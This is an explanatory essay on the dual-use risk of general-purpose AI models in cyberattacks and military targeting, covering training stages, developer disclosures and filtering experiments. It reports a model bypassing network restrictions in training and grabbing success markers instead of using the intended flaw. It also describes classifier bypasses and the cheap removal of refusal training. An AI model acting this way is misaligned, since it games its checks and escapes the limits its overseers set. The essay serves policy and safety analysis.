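# Dual-Use Risk of General-Purpose AI Models in Cyberattack and War

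## How a civilian AI model can also serve an attacker

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising documents or describing a photograph, because its developers train it on a very large and varied collection of data. They sell it mostly to civilian customers. The model is called dual-use because it can also help an intruder break into a computer network or help an army sort through intelligence on potential targets.

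General-purpose AI models are dual-use in both senses of the term. In arms control, a dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications, such as a rocket that can carry a weather satellite or a warhead. In computer security and biology, the term covers knowledge that can be used to protect or to harm, whether or not a military is involved. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used the second meaning when it wrote in June 2026 that much advanced use of AI is dual use, since a question that helps a security professional could be dangerous coming from a criminal.

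The request "find vulnerabilities in my code", an example from OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), can serve both a defender and an attacker. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that weakens its security. Suppose the owner of a small online shop gives a model the code for the shop's login page, which is part of a free software package that anyone can download. The model replies that the page copies whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so a visitor who types database code instead of a name could read every customer's record. The owner rewrites the faulty line. A thief who gives the model the same code and request gets the same answer, and tries the attack on every shop that uses the package and has not yet made the repair. The wording of the request does not show who owns the code or what the person asking will do next. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions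 meant to prevent misuse have also hindered legitimate security work.

### How developers build a model

A model is a neural network, a huge set of numbers called weights that determine the output for a given input. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages that overlap in practice.

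Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates, and some also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. The model then goes through pretraining, the largest stage, where it learns to predict the next piece of text, code or image. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A model that predicts the next line of a program well has learned a good deal about how programs work, and therefore about how they fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes AI systems' particular skill at finding flaws in public code to the large amount of such material available for training.

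In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as X-ray images for a model meant to help radiologists. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples produced by a stronger model, a technique known as distillation.

In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a later stage of training, the model attempts a task, an automatic check establishes whether it succeeded, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. In mathematics the check can compare the answer with a known one, and in programming it can run the code. Hacking suits this method well because success is often easy to check, for example by testing whether the attempt opened a protected file. A developer may set hacking tasks on purpose, which is targeted training. A model may also acquire much of the skill while learning to repair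 ordinary software, since finding a bug that crashes a program and finding one that lets an intruder in require similar reading of the code. Outsiders have trouble telling these two routes apart because the public knows little about how companies train their most advanced models. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from this later training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from model size.

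All of these stages create ability. Refusal training uses the same techniques to teach the model to decline certain requests, such as a plain request to steal passwords. Filters on use come last. These separate AI systems, usually called classifiers, check requests or answers and block the ones that look like misuse. Filters leave the model itself unchanged, and although refusal training alters the weights, it mostly changes when the model uses an ability and doesn't remove the ability.

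Anthropic's products show how much can depend on this last layer. In June 2026 the company released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic lifts this safeguard for Mythos users. In Anthropic's tests the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, while the company described Mythos as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model in the world. Those tests did not include attempts to bypass the classifiers, and in a brief trial the British government's AI Security Institute made some progress towards a general method of bypassing them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, again describes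 one model with two sets of safeguards.

OpenAI sorts its customers in a similar way. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the responses that users at different levels of access received to the same request. When asked for a working attack on a published flaw in React Server Components, a toolkit for building websites, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declined and offered defensive help. For a vetted user, GPT-5.5 wrote the attack and tested it, but it refused a further request to try the attack on a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists, carried out that request, against a test service. OpenAI chose these examples itself, but it also stated in May that it had trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a significant gain in capability. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported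 an improved version, which OpenAI called its strongest model yet for finding and helping to patch vulnerabilities. Because OpenAI describes this version as more capable too, its results cannot show the effect of looser refusals alone.

The developer's restraints are even weaker on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Filters on a company's servers do not apply to downloaded copies, and users can train the model to stop refusing requests. *Public Safety*, a chapter on open-weight models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while preserving its performance. Llama 2 was a weak model by present standards, but the low price is still informative because the researchers only had to remove the model's tendency to refuse, not teach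 it anything new.

### The steps of a cyberattack and of a military strike

Most cyberattacks follow a rough sequence. The attackers first study the target to learn which machines and programs it uses, a step known as reconnaissance. They then look for a vulnerability in one of those programs and need an exploit, a method of taking advantage of the flaw. Many flaws only make a program crash, and turning one into a working exploit may take days of skilled work. The first machine the attackers enter usually doesn't hold what they want, so they collect passwords, use them to reach other machines (lateral movement), and arrange to keep their access if someone restarts or repairs the first one. Finally, they steal the data or lock the files for ransom. Anthropic reports that its Mythos-class models are strong at finding and exploiting flaws and at several of the other steps, including reconnaissance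 and lateral movement.

Defenders do nearly all the same work as attackers. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks and report how they did it, and programmers often need a working exploit to confirm that a fix works. The main difference between a penetration tester and an attacker is permission, and a model largely has to trust users who say they have it.

The military counterpart is the kill chain, the sequence from gathering data on a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. US forces commonly divide it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For example, an analyst notices a vehicle in a satellite image, establishes what and where it is, and follows its movements. Commanders decide whether to strike and with which weapon. After the strike, analysts examine new images to see what it hit. Much of the early work is called ISTAR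 (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance), and a large part of it is reading intercepted messages, photographs, sensor records and field reports. Offices buy general-purpose models for similar tasks.

In a cyberattack, the model's output can be the weapon, because an exploit is text that a computer runs. In a kill chain, the output is a summary, a name on a list or a set of coordinates, and people and weapons further along the chain cause any harm. This difference affects what investigators can prove. A tester can run an exploit on a spare machine and see within minutes whether it works. A mistaken target recommendation may look like a sound one until someone examines the site, and even then the records may not show what the model contributed.

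### Telling civilian from military use

Governments have long dealt with dual-use technology by looking for outward differences between its peaceful and military forms. This is easy with a missile silo, which is large, fixed and visible from above, but *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The arms-control term "distinguishability" means how easily other states can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, applies the term to AI.

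Hickey compares general-purpose models with older military software, which was narrow. The American Aegis system can shoot down short- and medium-range missiles but would do poorly at most other jobs. Deploying it could therefore show that the United States was guarding against Iran's missiles, without alarming Russia. Deploying a general-purpose model doesn't reveal its purpose in this way, because the same model can answer a shop's customers or summarise intelligence reports. A model that already recognises objects in photographs could, after fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data, detect the movements of an adversary's missiles.

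The argument depends mainly on how difficult it is to convert a civilian model to military use. Hickey includes in this difficulty the research that a military application needs, integration with weapons and existing defence systems, testing, and the time all this takes. When conversion is difficult, other states have a chance to notice it. For general-purpose models, the expensive stage is pretraining, which looks the same whatever its purpose. The fine-tuning that adapts a model to a military task is cheap and needs far less data. A government can therefore pretrain a model openly, for ordinary economic reasons, and quietly fine-tune it for military use later. An inspector would learn more from the fine-tuning data than from the pretraining data, but the fine-tuning data is also easier to hide because there is less of it. Monitoring computing power helps only somewhat. Outsiders can see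 a data centre, but Daley notes that the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

Hickey also expresses this as a ratio, *y/x*, where *x* is the percentage rise in civilian ability and *y* is the resulting percentage rise in military ability. A ratio close to 1 means that civilian progress raises military ability by almost the same percentage. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the ratio is more useful for framing the problem than for measuring it. In July 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low, because models were too unreliable for most military work and armed forces would have to test them and retrain staff. Official policy has since changed considerably. In June 2026 President Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their personnel, according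 to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The argument that a civilian model can also serve an attacker applies best to planning, research and analysis, which include much of ISTAR, and to hacking, where an attacker may need no special equipment. It applies less well to military hardware, which Hickey rates as highly distinguishable from civilian hardware. Hickey also observes that a drone needs a small, fast model on board, unlike the large models that run in data centres.

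In 2023, US Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) and uses across a wide range of contexts (Federal Register, 2023). The model also had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer supplied it with safeguards, because the test was its underlying ability.

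The examples in the 2023 executive order did not include targeting in war. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that the wider debate's focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has drawn attention away from the current use of AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. The order also required developers to report models above a set amount of training computation, but Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Its June 2026 successor tells agencies to identify the models that matter by their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the test again omits targeting.

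Definitions of this kind identify a dangerous ability once a model has it, but they do not explain whether offensive capability comes from general progress, the training data or a developer's deliberate choice. Other open questions are how strong the evidence is that this capability has done harm, in computer networks and in war, and what the consequences are of only a few firms holding the most capable models.

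## What developers disclose about training for cyber skills

A developer's own account of how it trained a model is the most direct evidence of where the model's hacking ability comes from. Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed this in announcements, technical posts and system cards (the reports on capabilities and safety that developers publish with a new model). Anthropic has described the ability as a by-product of general progress. OpenAI once gave a similar account, but has since disclosed that it deliberately trains some models for cyber skills.

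### Anthropic's by-product account

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it withheld from the public largely because of its skill at breaking into software. In a technical post that Anthropic published the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They attributed the abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they said also made the model better at repairing flaws.

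It is plausible that training a model to program and work autonomously also makes it better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's tests, the model received a program's source code, an isolated computer to run it on, and a short request to find a vulnerability. In a typical attempt, it read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check, repeating this until it ended with either a report and a demonstration exploit or no finding. Programmers look for ordinary bugs in much the same way. Autonomy matters because an exploit can take many steps, and a model that completes only some of them doesn't produce a working exploit.

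Steady general progress can produce a sudden jump in how often a model completes exploits. If an exploit takes 20 consecutive steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete it in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step, the model will complete it in about 36%. Real exploits don't divide so neatly, and a model can often go back and correct a mistake, but a moderate improvement in general skill could still look dramatic on a test that counts only finished exploits.

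Carlini and colleagues tested the model on zero-days, flaws that nobody had previously reported, to address the suspicion that it was repeating attacks it had read about. The answers could not have been in the training data, so the model could not have recalled them. It could still have had extensive practice on other flaws, which is the point in dispute.

### The targeted-training hypothesis

The opposing hypothesis is that Anthropic did include hacking tasks in the reinforcement learning of Mythos Preview, and that those tasks produced most of the jump in its cyber skills. This is an outsider's inference from published results.

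Attacks are easy to check automatically, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Carlini and colleagues used Address Sanitizer, which detects when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. With such tools to filter out false alarms, all 112 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found in the Firefox browser were real. Programs can also check finished exploits. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, a test built on flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Without a human or AI judge, it scores each attempt on 16 separate capabilities, the highest of which is running any code the attacker chooses. For the harder capabilities, it repeats the attack with the computer's memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by copying down a leaked address.

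Practice material is also plentiful, since anyone can download the source code of a vast amount of software. Anthropic was already running its models regularly against about 1,000 open-source projects and grading the worst crash they could cause on a five-step scale. A training task needs a target, a safe place to attack it and an automatic score, and a test like this has all three. Developers could also reuse for hacking the isolated environments they had built for models to practise ordinary programming. Models' programming skill would help them start learning to hack, because reinforcement learning teaches a model little until it succeeds at least occasionally.

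A larger pretraining run tends to improve a model moderately at nearly everything, whereas reinforcement learning on one kind of task can sharply improve that one ability. Mythos Preview's gains were uneven, with the largest in cyberattack, substantial gains in software engineering and smaller ones in most other areas. On one set of Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

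Of these four points, only the unevenness is evidence about what Anthropic did. The others show that hacking practice would have been easy to add, which is true for every large developer. The arithmetic of long chains could also explain the unevenness. The hypothesis can be true only if Anthropic's statement is false or narrowly worded. Narrow wording is quite possible, because a company could mix some security exercises into a large collection of programming tasks and still truthfully say that it had not explicitly trained the model to write browser exploits.

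A model may also get hacking practice that nobody planned. Anthropic has reported that Mythos Preview bypassed network restrictions in about 0.01% of its training episodes and downloaded data that gave it a shortcut through the task. If the shortcut led to a passing result, the training may well have rewarded the bypass. If the model made hundreds of millions of attempts in training, which is an outside guess, this would have happened tens of thousands of times. It is unclear how much the model learned from these episodes, because repeating one trick may make a model more willing to break rules without making it much better at finding new flaws.

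Automatic checks also reward unintended solutions. In ExploitGym, another test that Cheng and colleagues describe, Mythos Preview retrieved the hidden text that marks success in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them.

Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote *Mind the Gap*, argues that laboratories build cyber skills into their models on purpose and should disclose the data and rewards they use. Her case for disclosure is stronger than her claim about purpose, because even if Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is accurate, confirming it would require the data and rewards. The main objection to disclosure is that a detailed list of tasks and rewards would also help anyone who wanted to train a hacking model. A developer could meet that objection by showing the list to an independent evaluator in confidence.

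### OpenAI's direct training of GPT-5.3-Codex

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025), its announcement of a programming model, that general advances had also brought jumps in specialised fields such as cybersecurity. It reported a sharp rise on one of its main cyber tests with each of GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described the new model as the first that the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". If large gains come from targeted training, this model should have scored much higher than GPT-5.2-Codex. The test results, most of them from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), are mixed.

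The system card reports no material change in peak performance on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, which are security puzzles in which the model proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The announcement, however, reports a rise from 67.4% to 77.6% on capture-the-flag challenges. Different scoring may explain the discrepancy. The system card measures whether the model solves a puzzle at least once in twelve tries, which can stay flat even as the model becomes more likely to succeed on each try.

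OpenAI also commissioned tests from Irregular, a company that evaluates the security of AI models. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex "appears materially similar" to GPT-5.2-Codex and to the general model GPT-5.2. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of Irregular's long, multi-stage attack scenarios. The table gives scores on Irregular's shorter tasks, OpenAI's other cyber tests, and three tests of general computer work.

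| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's cyber range | Carry out multi-step attacks on a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
| Irregular, network attacks | Carry out common attacks and reconnaissance | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular, vulnerability research | Find flaws and write exploits | 75% | 72% |
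| Irregular, evasion | Avoid detection by security controls | 52% | 53% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solve software engineering tasks | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work through a text command line | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Use a desktop computer | 38.2% | 64.7% |

The small fall in vulnerability research fits the targeted-training account least well, because that ability is the closest to the one OpenAI trained. GPT-5.2, which was not specially adapted for programming, scored higher still, at 80%. But Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's command-line tool and the two older models in its own software, and that difference alone can change scores. CVE-Bench has a different weakness, since a model that already scores 87% has little room to improve. OpenAI also ran only 34 of the test's 40 challenges.

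GPT-5.3-Codex improved most clearly on the cyber range, a simulated network on which the model attempts a whole attack. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials, so a difference of one scenario means little, such as the one between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which passed nine, and its successor GPT-5.2-Codex, which passed eight. GPT-5.3-Codex's gain of four over GPT-5.2-Codex is harder to dismiss, and two of the new passes point to different causes. In one scenario, the model recognized that a server was running an altered program, found a copy, worked out how it functioned without seeing the source code, and broke in. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. Direct training on vulnerabilities ought to improve this kind of skill. The other scenario had a simple plan but an unreliable connection to the machines under attack,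 so success depended on persistent, repeated probing. OpenAI took this second success as a sign of better control over long tasks. The large gains on Terminal-Bench and OSWorld suggest the same thing, as neither is a hacking test.

These scores can't refute the targeted-training account, because OpenAI did not disclose how much of this training the model received. A small amount could have had a small effect, or could have kept the scores from falling. The gains can't prove the account either, because the model improved in other ways at the same time. Isolating the effect would require comparing GPT-5.3-Codex with an identical model without the vulnerability training, and OpenAI has published no such comparison.

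The order of events supports the by-product account somewhat more than the scores do. If GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI directly trained to find vulnerabilities, the three sharp rises of 2025 happened without such training. But OpenAI's claim covers only finding vulnerabilities, so earlier models may have been trained on other security tasks. All three models had also received extra training in programming, so "general progress" here includes a great deal of deliberate work on a related skill.

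### Models that Anthropic kept away from cyber tasks

Anthropic also tried to limit the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026, a week after announcing Mythos Preview. It disclosed that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, that is, to lower them more than its other abilities. Opus 4.7 was weaker at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so its lower scores are poor evidence that the effort worked.

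Anthropic took a simpler approach with its next two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It intentionally avoided training them on cyber tasks, according to a July 2026 statement quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Opus 5 became much better at these tasks anyway. According to Anthropic figures reported by Quartz (2026), Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time in a test on open-source software, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, the company's strongest cyber model at the time. But Opus 5 turned them into working exploits in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

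The 79.4% figure is good evidence that a developer can get most of the ability to find flaws without aiming for it. The exploit figures are harder to interpret. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presents the gap as the intended result of leaving out offensive training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* claims the best results yet on evaluations of coding and knowledge work, so weak programming probably doesn't explain the gap. If leaving out cyber tasks held Opus 5 back, Mythos 5 presumably had some training on them.

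That inference seems to conflict with Anthropic's April statement, which attributed Mythos Preview's exploits to general improvement. Both could be true, since Mythos 5 is a later model and Anthropic may have added cyber tasks after April. Alternatively, writing exploits may demand more general ability than finding flaws. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as close in ability to Fable 5, the public version of the same model as Mythos 5, but a small shortfall on each step could become a large one over a whole exploit. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic calls general gains only the "likely" source of any cyber skill the model has.

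Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training. According to SecurityWeek, it also blocks the model from generating exploits, carrying out penetration tests and scanning compiled programs for flaws. These restrictions suggest that leaving out the training did not make the model harmless.

In its review of the evidence on Mythos, the research group Epoch AI likewise separates discovering flaws from exploiting them. It also notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. The two companies reached a similar level within weeks of each other, which could mean that the skill comes with general progress or, equally, that both were training for it.

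### Versions trained to refuse less

OpenAI made its reduced-refusal versions deliberately. In December 2025, it announced an invitation-only pilot of more permissive models for security professionals. It introduced the first separately named version, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April 2026 and GPT-5.5-Cyber a month later.

OpenAI trains its general model to decline certain cyber requests. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the company sorted cyber requests into three groups, which it used both to train the model and to monitor users. The model fully answers low-risk requests, such as educational ones. When a request could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, such as one for a complex exploit, the model gives what help it can but leaves out the riskiest details. It refuses to take part in harmful actions against other people's systems, such as stealing passwords. To make a specialist version, OpenAI trains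 the general model further so that it declines fewer requests. OpenAI can relax its separate filters for approved users without further training.

Figures in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published in August, show how much a model's compliance with cyber requests depends on its training. OpenAI gave several models advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine, and counted how often they complied. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its usual safeguards and 2.0% for approved users without the outside filters, so nearly all the refusals on these requests came from the model itself. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from the same model, completed 95.0%, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%. The figures don't measure whether the resulting attacks work.

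The specialist versions differ in how much new skill OpenAI tried to add. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities, including analyzing compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI mainly aimed to make the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, as with GPT-5.4-Cyber, it aimed for both permissiveness and new skill, and trained the model to find zero-days and combine several flaws into one attack.

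Because GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol share a starting point, they make a better comparison than GPT-5.3-Codex and its predecessor. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into exploits on ExploitGym, and at finding new flaws and judging their severity. Sol did better on a test that combined finding flaws with reporting them, which OpenAI attributed to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. Sol also scored higher on ExploitBench, where the attacks are harder because more of the browser's defences are switched on, although the gap narrowed when both models had twice as many turns. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6-Cyber had improved on some tasks it was directly trained for, but not enough to reach "Critical", the highest level on its cyber risk scale.

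Targeted training of an already strong model thus produced real but narrow gains. Even these gains may have other causes, because GPT-5.6-Cyber also tends to reason longer before answering, and a model that refuses less can score higher without knowing more. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* concluded that the main change was in compliance rather than raw intelligence. The completion rates support that conclusion, but it leaves out the training in exploit development that OpenAI describes.

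Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, like the other versions of these paired products, are one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September. Comparing them therefore cannot show how the model acquired its cyber skills.

### What the documents leave out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers training data and process in four short paragraphs out of more than 240 pages. The model learned from public information on the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic then gave it "substantial" further training to make it a well-behaved assistant. These paragraphs do not list the tasks used in reinforcement learning or explain how Anthropic rewarded success. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on the July release of Opus 5, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods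 as undisclosed.

The developers also don't define their key terms. Anthropic says it did not "explicitly" train Mythos Preview for hacking and kept "cyber tasks" out of Opus 5's training, while OpenAI says it "directly" trained GPT-5.3-Codex to identify vulnerabilities. Repairing an exploitable memory error might count as programming at one company and as security at the other. Anthropic may also have excluded cyber tasks only from the later stages of training. Pretraining data from the public internet can include security manuals, published exploits and solutions to old capture-the-flag puzzles, and a model could learn from these without ever attempting a hacking task.

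Anthropic probably has some of the missing evidence. It saves snapshots of a model during training, but unless otherwise stated, the Mythos Preview card reports results only from the final snapshot. Cyber scores from earlier snapshots could show whether the ability to write exploits appeared during pretraining or later training. If the model practiced security tasks and ordinary programming at the same time, though, these scores would not separate their effects. To do that, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the security tasks and once without.

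## Experiments that add or remove training material

If two models differ only in one body of training material, and their scores differ by more than chance would produce, the material caused the difference. Researchers have run such comparisons, though on models much smaller than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

Some experiments remove material from the pretraining data, and others give a finished model additional training. Most of the removal experiments concern biology or medicine, which are easier to separate from the rest of the training data than hacking is.

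### Removing dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words and fragments of words). The baseline model was trained on an ordinary collection of documents. For the filtered models, the researchers listed terms common in papers on dangerous biology and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strict filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A more lenient version used a second program in the last stage of training to check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model received the same amount.

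The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. A model can score 46% on the original questions by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and scored between chance and the baseline model on the multiple-choice version. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

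The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge. They trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subjects, in 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining better than models with such safeguards in nearly every comparison. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a trained model's processing of dangerous subjects, but did not restore the filtered knowledge. Someone who removes a model's refusal training can use the knowledge it still has, but they have to teach a filtered model what it is missing.

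In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a retraining run like the ones in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the text to be the harder part, and point out that creating the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000. Text about hacking would be much easier to get, because an attacker could collect most of it from the internet for free.

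The filtered models could also use dangerous information that they had not learned in training if it was given to them. They did well on an open-book test of 1,000 questions, in which the researchers supplied the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with open-book access. This weakness matters more for hacking than for biology, because a model looking for flaws in a program usually has the source code, and an agent with a web connection can look up much of the other information it needs.

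O'Brien and colleagues also had another model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. The false papers did not noticeably reduce the models' knowledge, and they often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models better at guessing. Their main experiment used models that were weak for their size and had no training in following instructions, and it tested them only on short questions, so the results don't show whether a filtered model could help someone through a long project.

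Partial removal seems to do much less. OpenAI filtered some hazardous text out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which has similar general ability but whose training data was not cut in the same way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two performed about equally. The models differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a paired experiment, but it suggests that a model can learn a subject about as well from half the usual material.

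### Larger models and stronger filters

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering individual tokens weakened the models' medical knowledge as much as filtering whole documents did, with less damage to other knowledge. They trained models of different sizes, the largest about a hundred times the size of the smallest, and the filter had more effect on larger models. For the largest, they estimated that a filtered model would need about 7,000 times as much training computation to match an unfiltered one on medical text.

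Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein language models, which learn to predict the building blocks of proteins much as a text model predicts words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. The filtered models were worse at predicting viral proteins, and the gap widened with size because the unfiltered models improved faster. Filtering hardly changed predictions for other proteins.

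Retraining on the removed proteins closed the gap almost completely at every size. Larger models took more computation to retrain, but even the largest needed less than $80 of chip time. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some differences between sizes could be due to chance. In the protein models, recovery required a larger share of the original training as model size grew, which they note conflicts with a finding by Rathi and Radford on how recovery scales. It is therefore uncertain how well a filter would protect a much larger model against retraining.

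Viral proteins were easy to filter out in the protein experiment because the models learned very little from them about other proteins, so leaving them out did almost no harm elsewhere. Software is harder to separate into parts that can be removed without affecting the rest.

### Why code resists filtering

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) included cybersecurity in an experiment that removed subjects from training data. The full training data consisted of web pages, program code, general scientific papers and a small amount of text on four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Using models with 800 million parameters, they compared one trained on all of this material with others whose training data included only one of the special subjects or none.

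The researchers score the filtered model on each subject by finding how far through training the full model was when it predicted text on that subject equally well. A score of 1 means the filtered model matches the full model at the end of training, and 0.5 means it matches the full model halfway through. In experiments with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models scored lower on the removed subjects, while scores on the remaining material stayed close to 1.

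Filtering normally requires a separate training run for every version of a model. Roland and colleagues also tested a method, GRAM, that trains a single model with a small detachable part for each specialized subject. With one part switched off, the model did about as poorly on that part's subject as a filtered model. GRAM needed one-fifth of the training computation because one run replaced five. A developer could use such a method to give the public a model that lacks a skill and give vetted defenders the same model with the skill. Anthropic's paired products, by contrast, differ only in their safeguards.

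But the experiment did not remove the ability to hack. Its cybersecurity material consisted of research papers, while program code stayed in the general collection. The researchers measured how well the models predicted the text of such papers, not whether they could find a flaw or break into a system. The main scores also average several removed subjects, so they don't show the effect on cybersecurity alone. The retraining test was also mild, using about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*.

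Removing the code itself would be much harder, because the knowledge needed to repair a flaw largely overlaps with the knowledge needed to exploit it. Suppose a program reserves space for a name of 64 characters and then copies in whatever the user types. A longer name spills over into the neighbouring memory. A programmer fixing this flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to notice that the program never checks the length and understand what the extra characters could overwrite. When the programmer publishes the repair, the new line shows where the flaw was, and the accompanying note often explains why it was dangerous. A model could learn from such repairs how to find flaws, but a filter that removed them all from the training data would also remove much of the material that teaches the model to write safe programs.

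Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous skill overlaps substantially with a useful one, there may be no way to separate them cleanly, a problem they call entangled capabilities.

Newer methods do help when developers can't label all their data correctly. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training text, models trained with ordinary filtering still scored 0.85 on the removed subjects because they learned from the unlabelled half. GRAM lowered the score to 0.60. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a related method, Selective Gradient Masking, also tolerates wrong labels and beat filtering in an experiment that removed biology from Wikipedia text. Both methods still depend on a correct label existing. A fix for a memory error belongs under both ordinary programming and hacking, so even a perfect labeller would have to choose arbitrarily.

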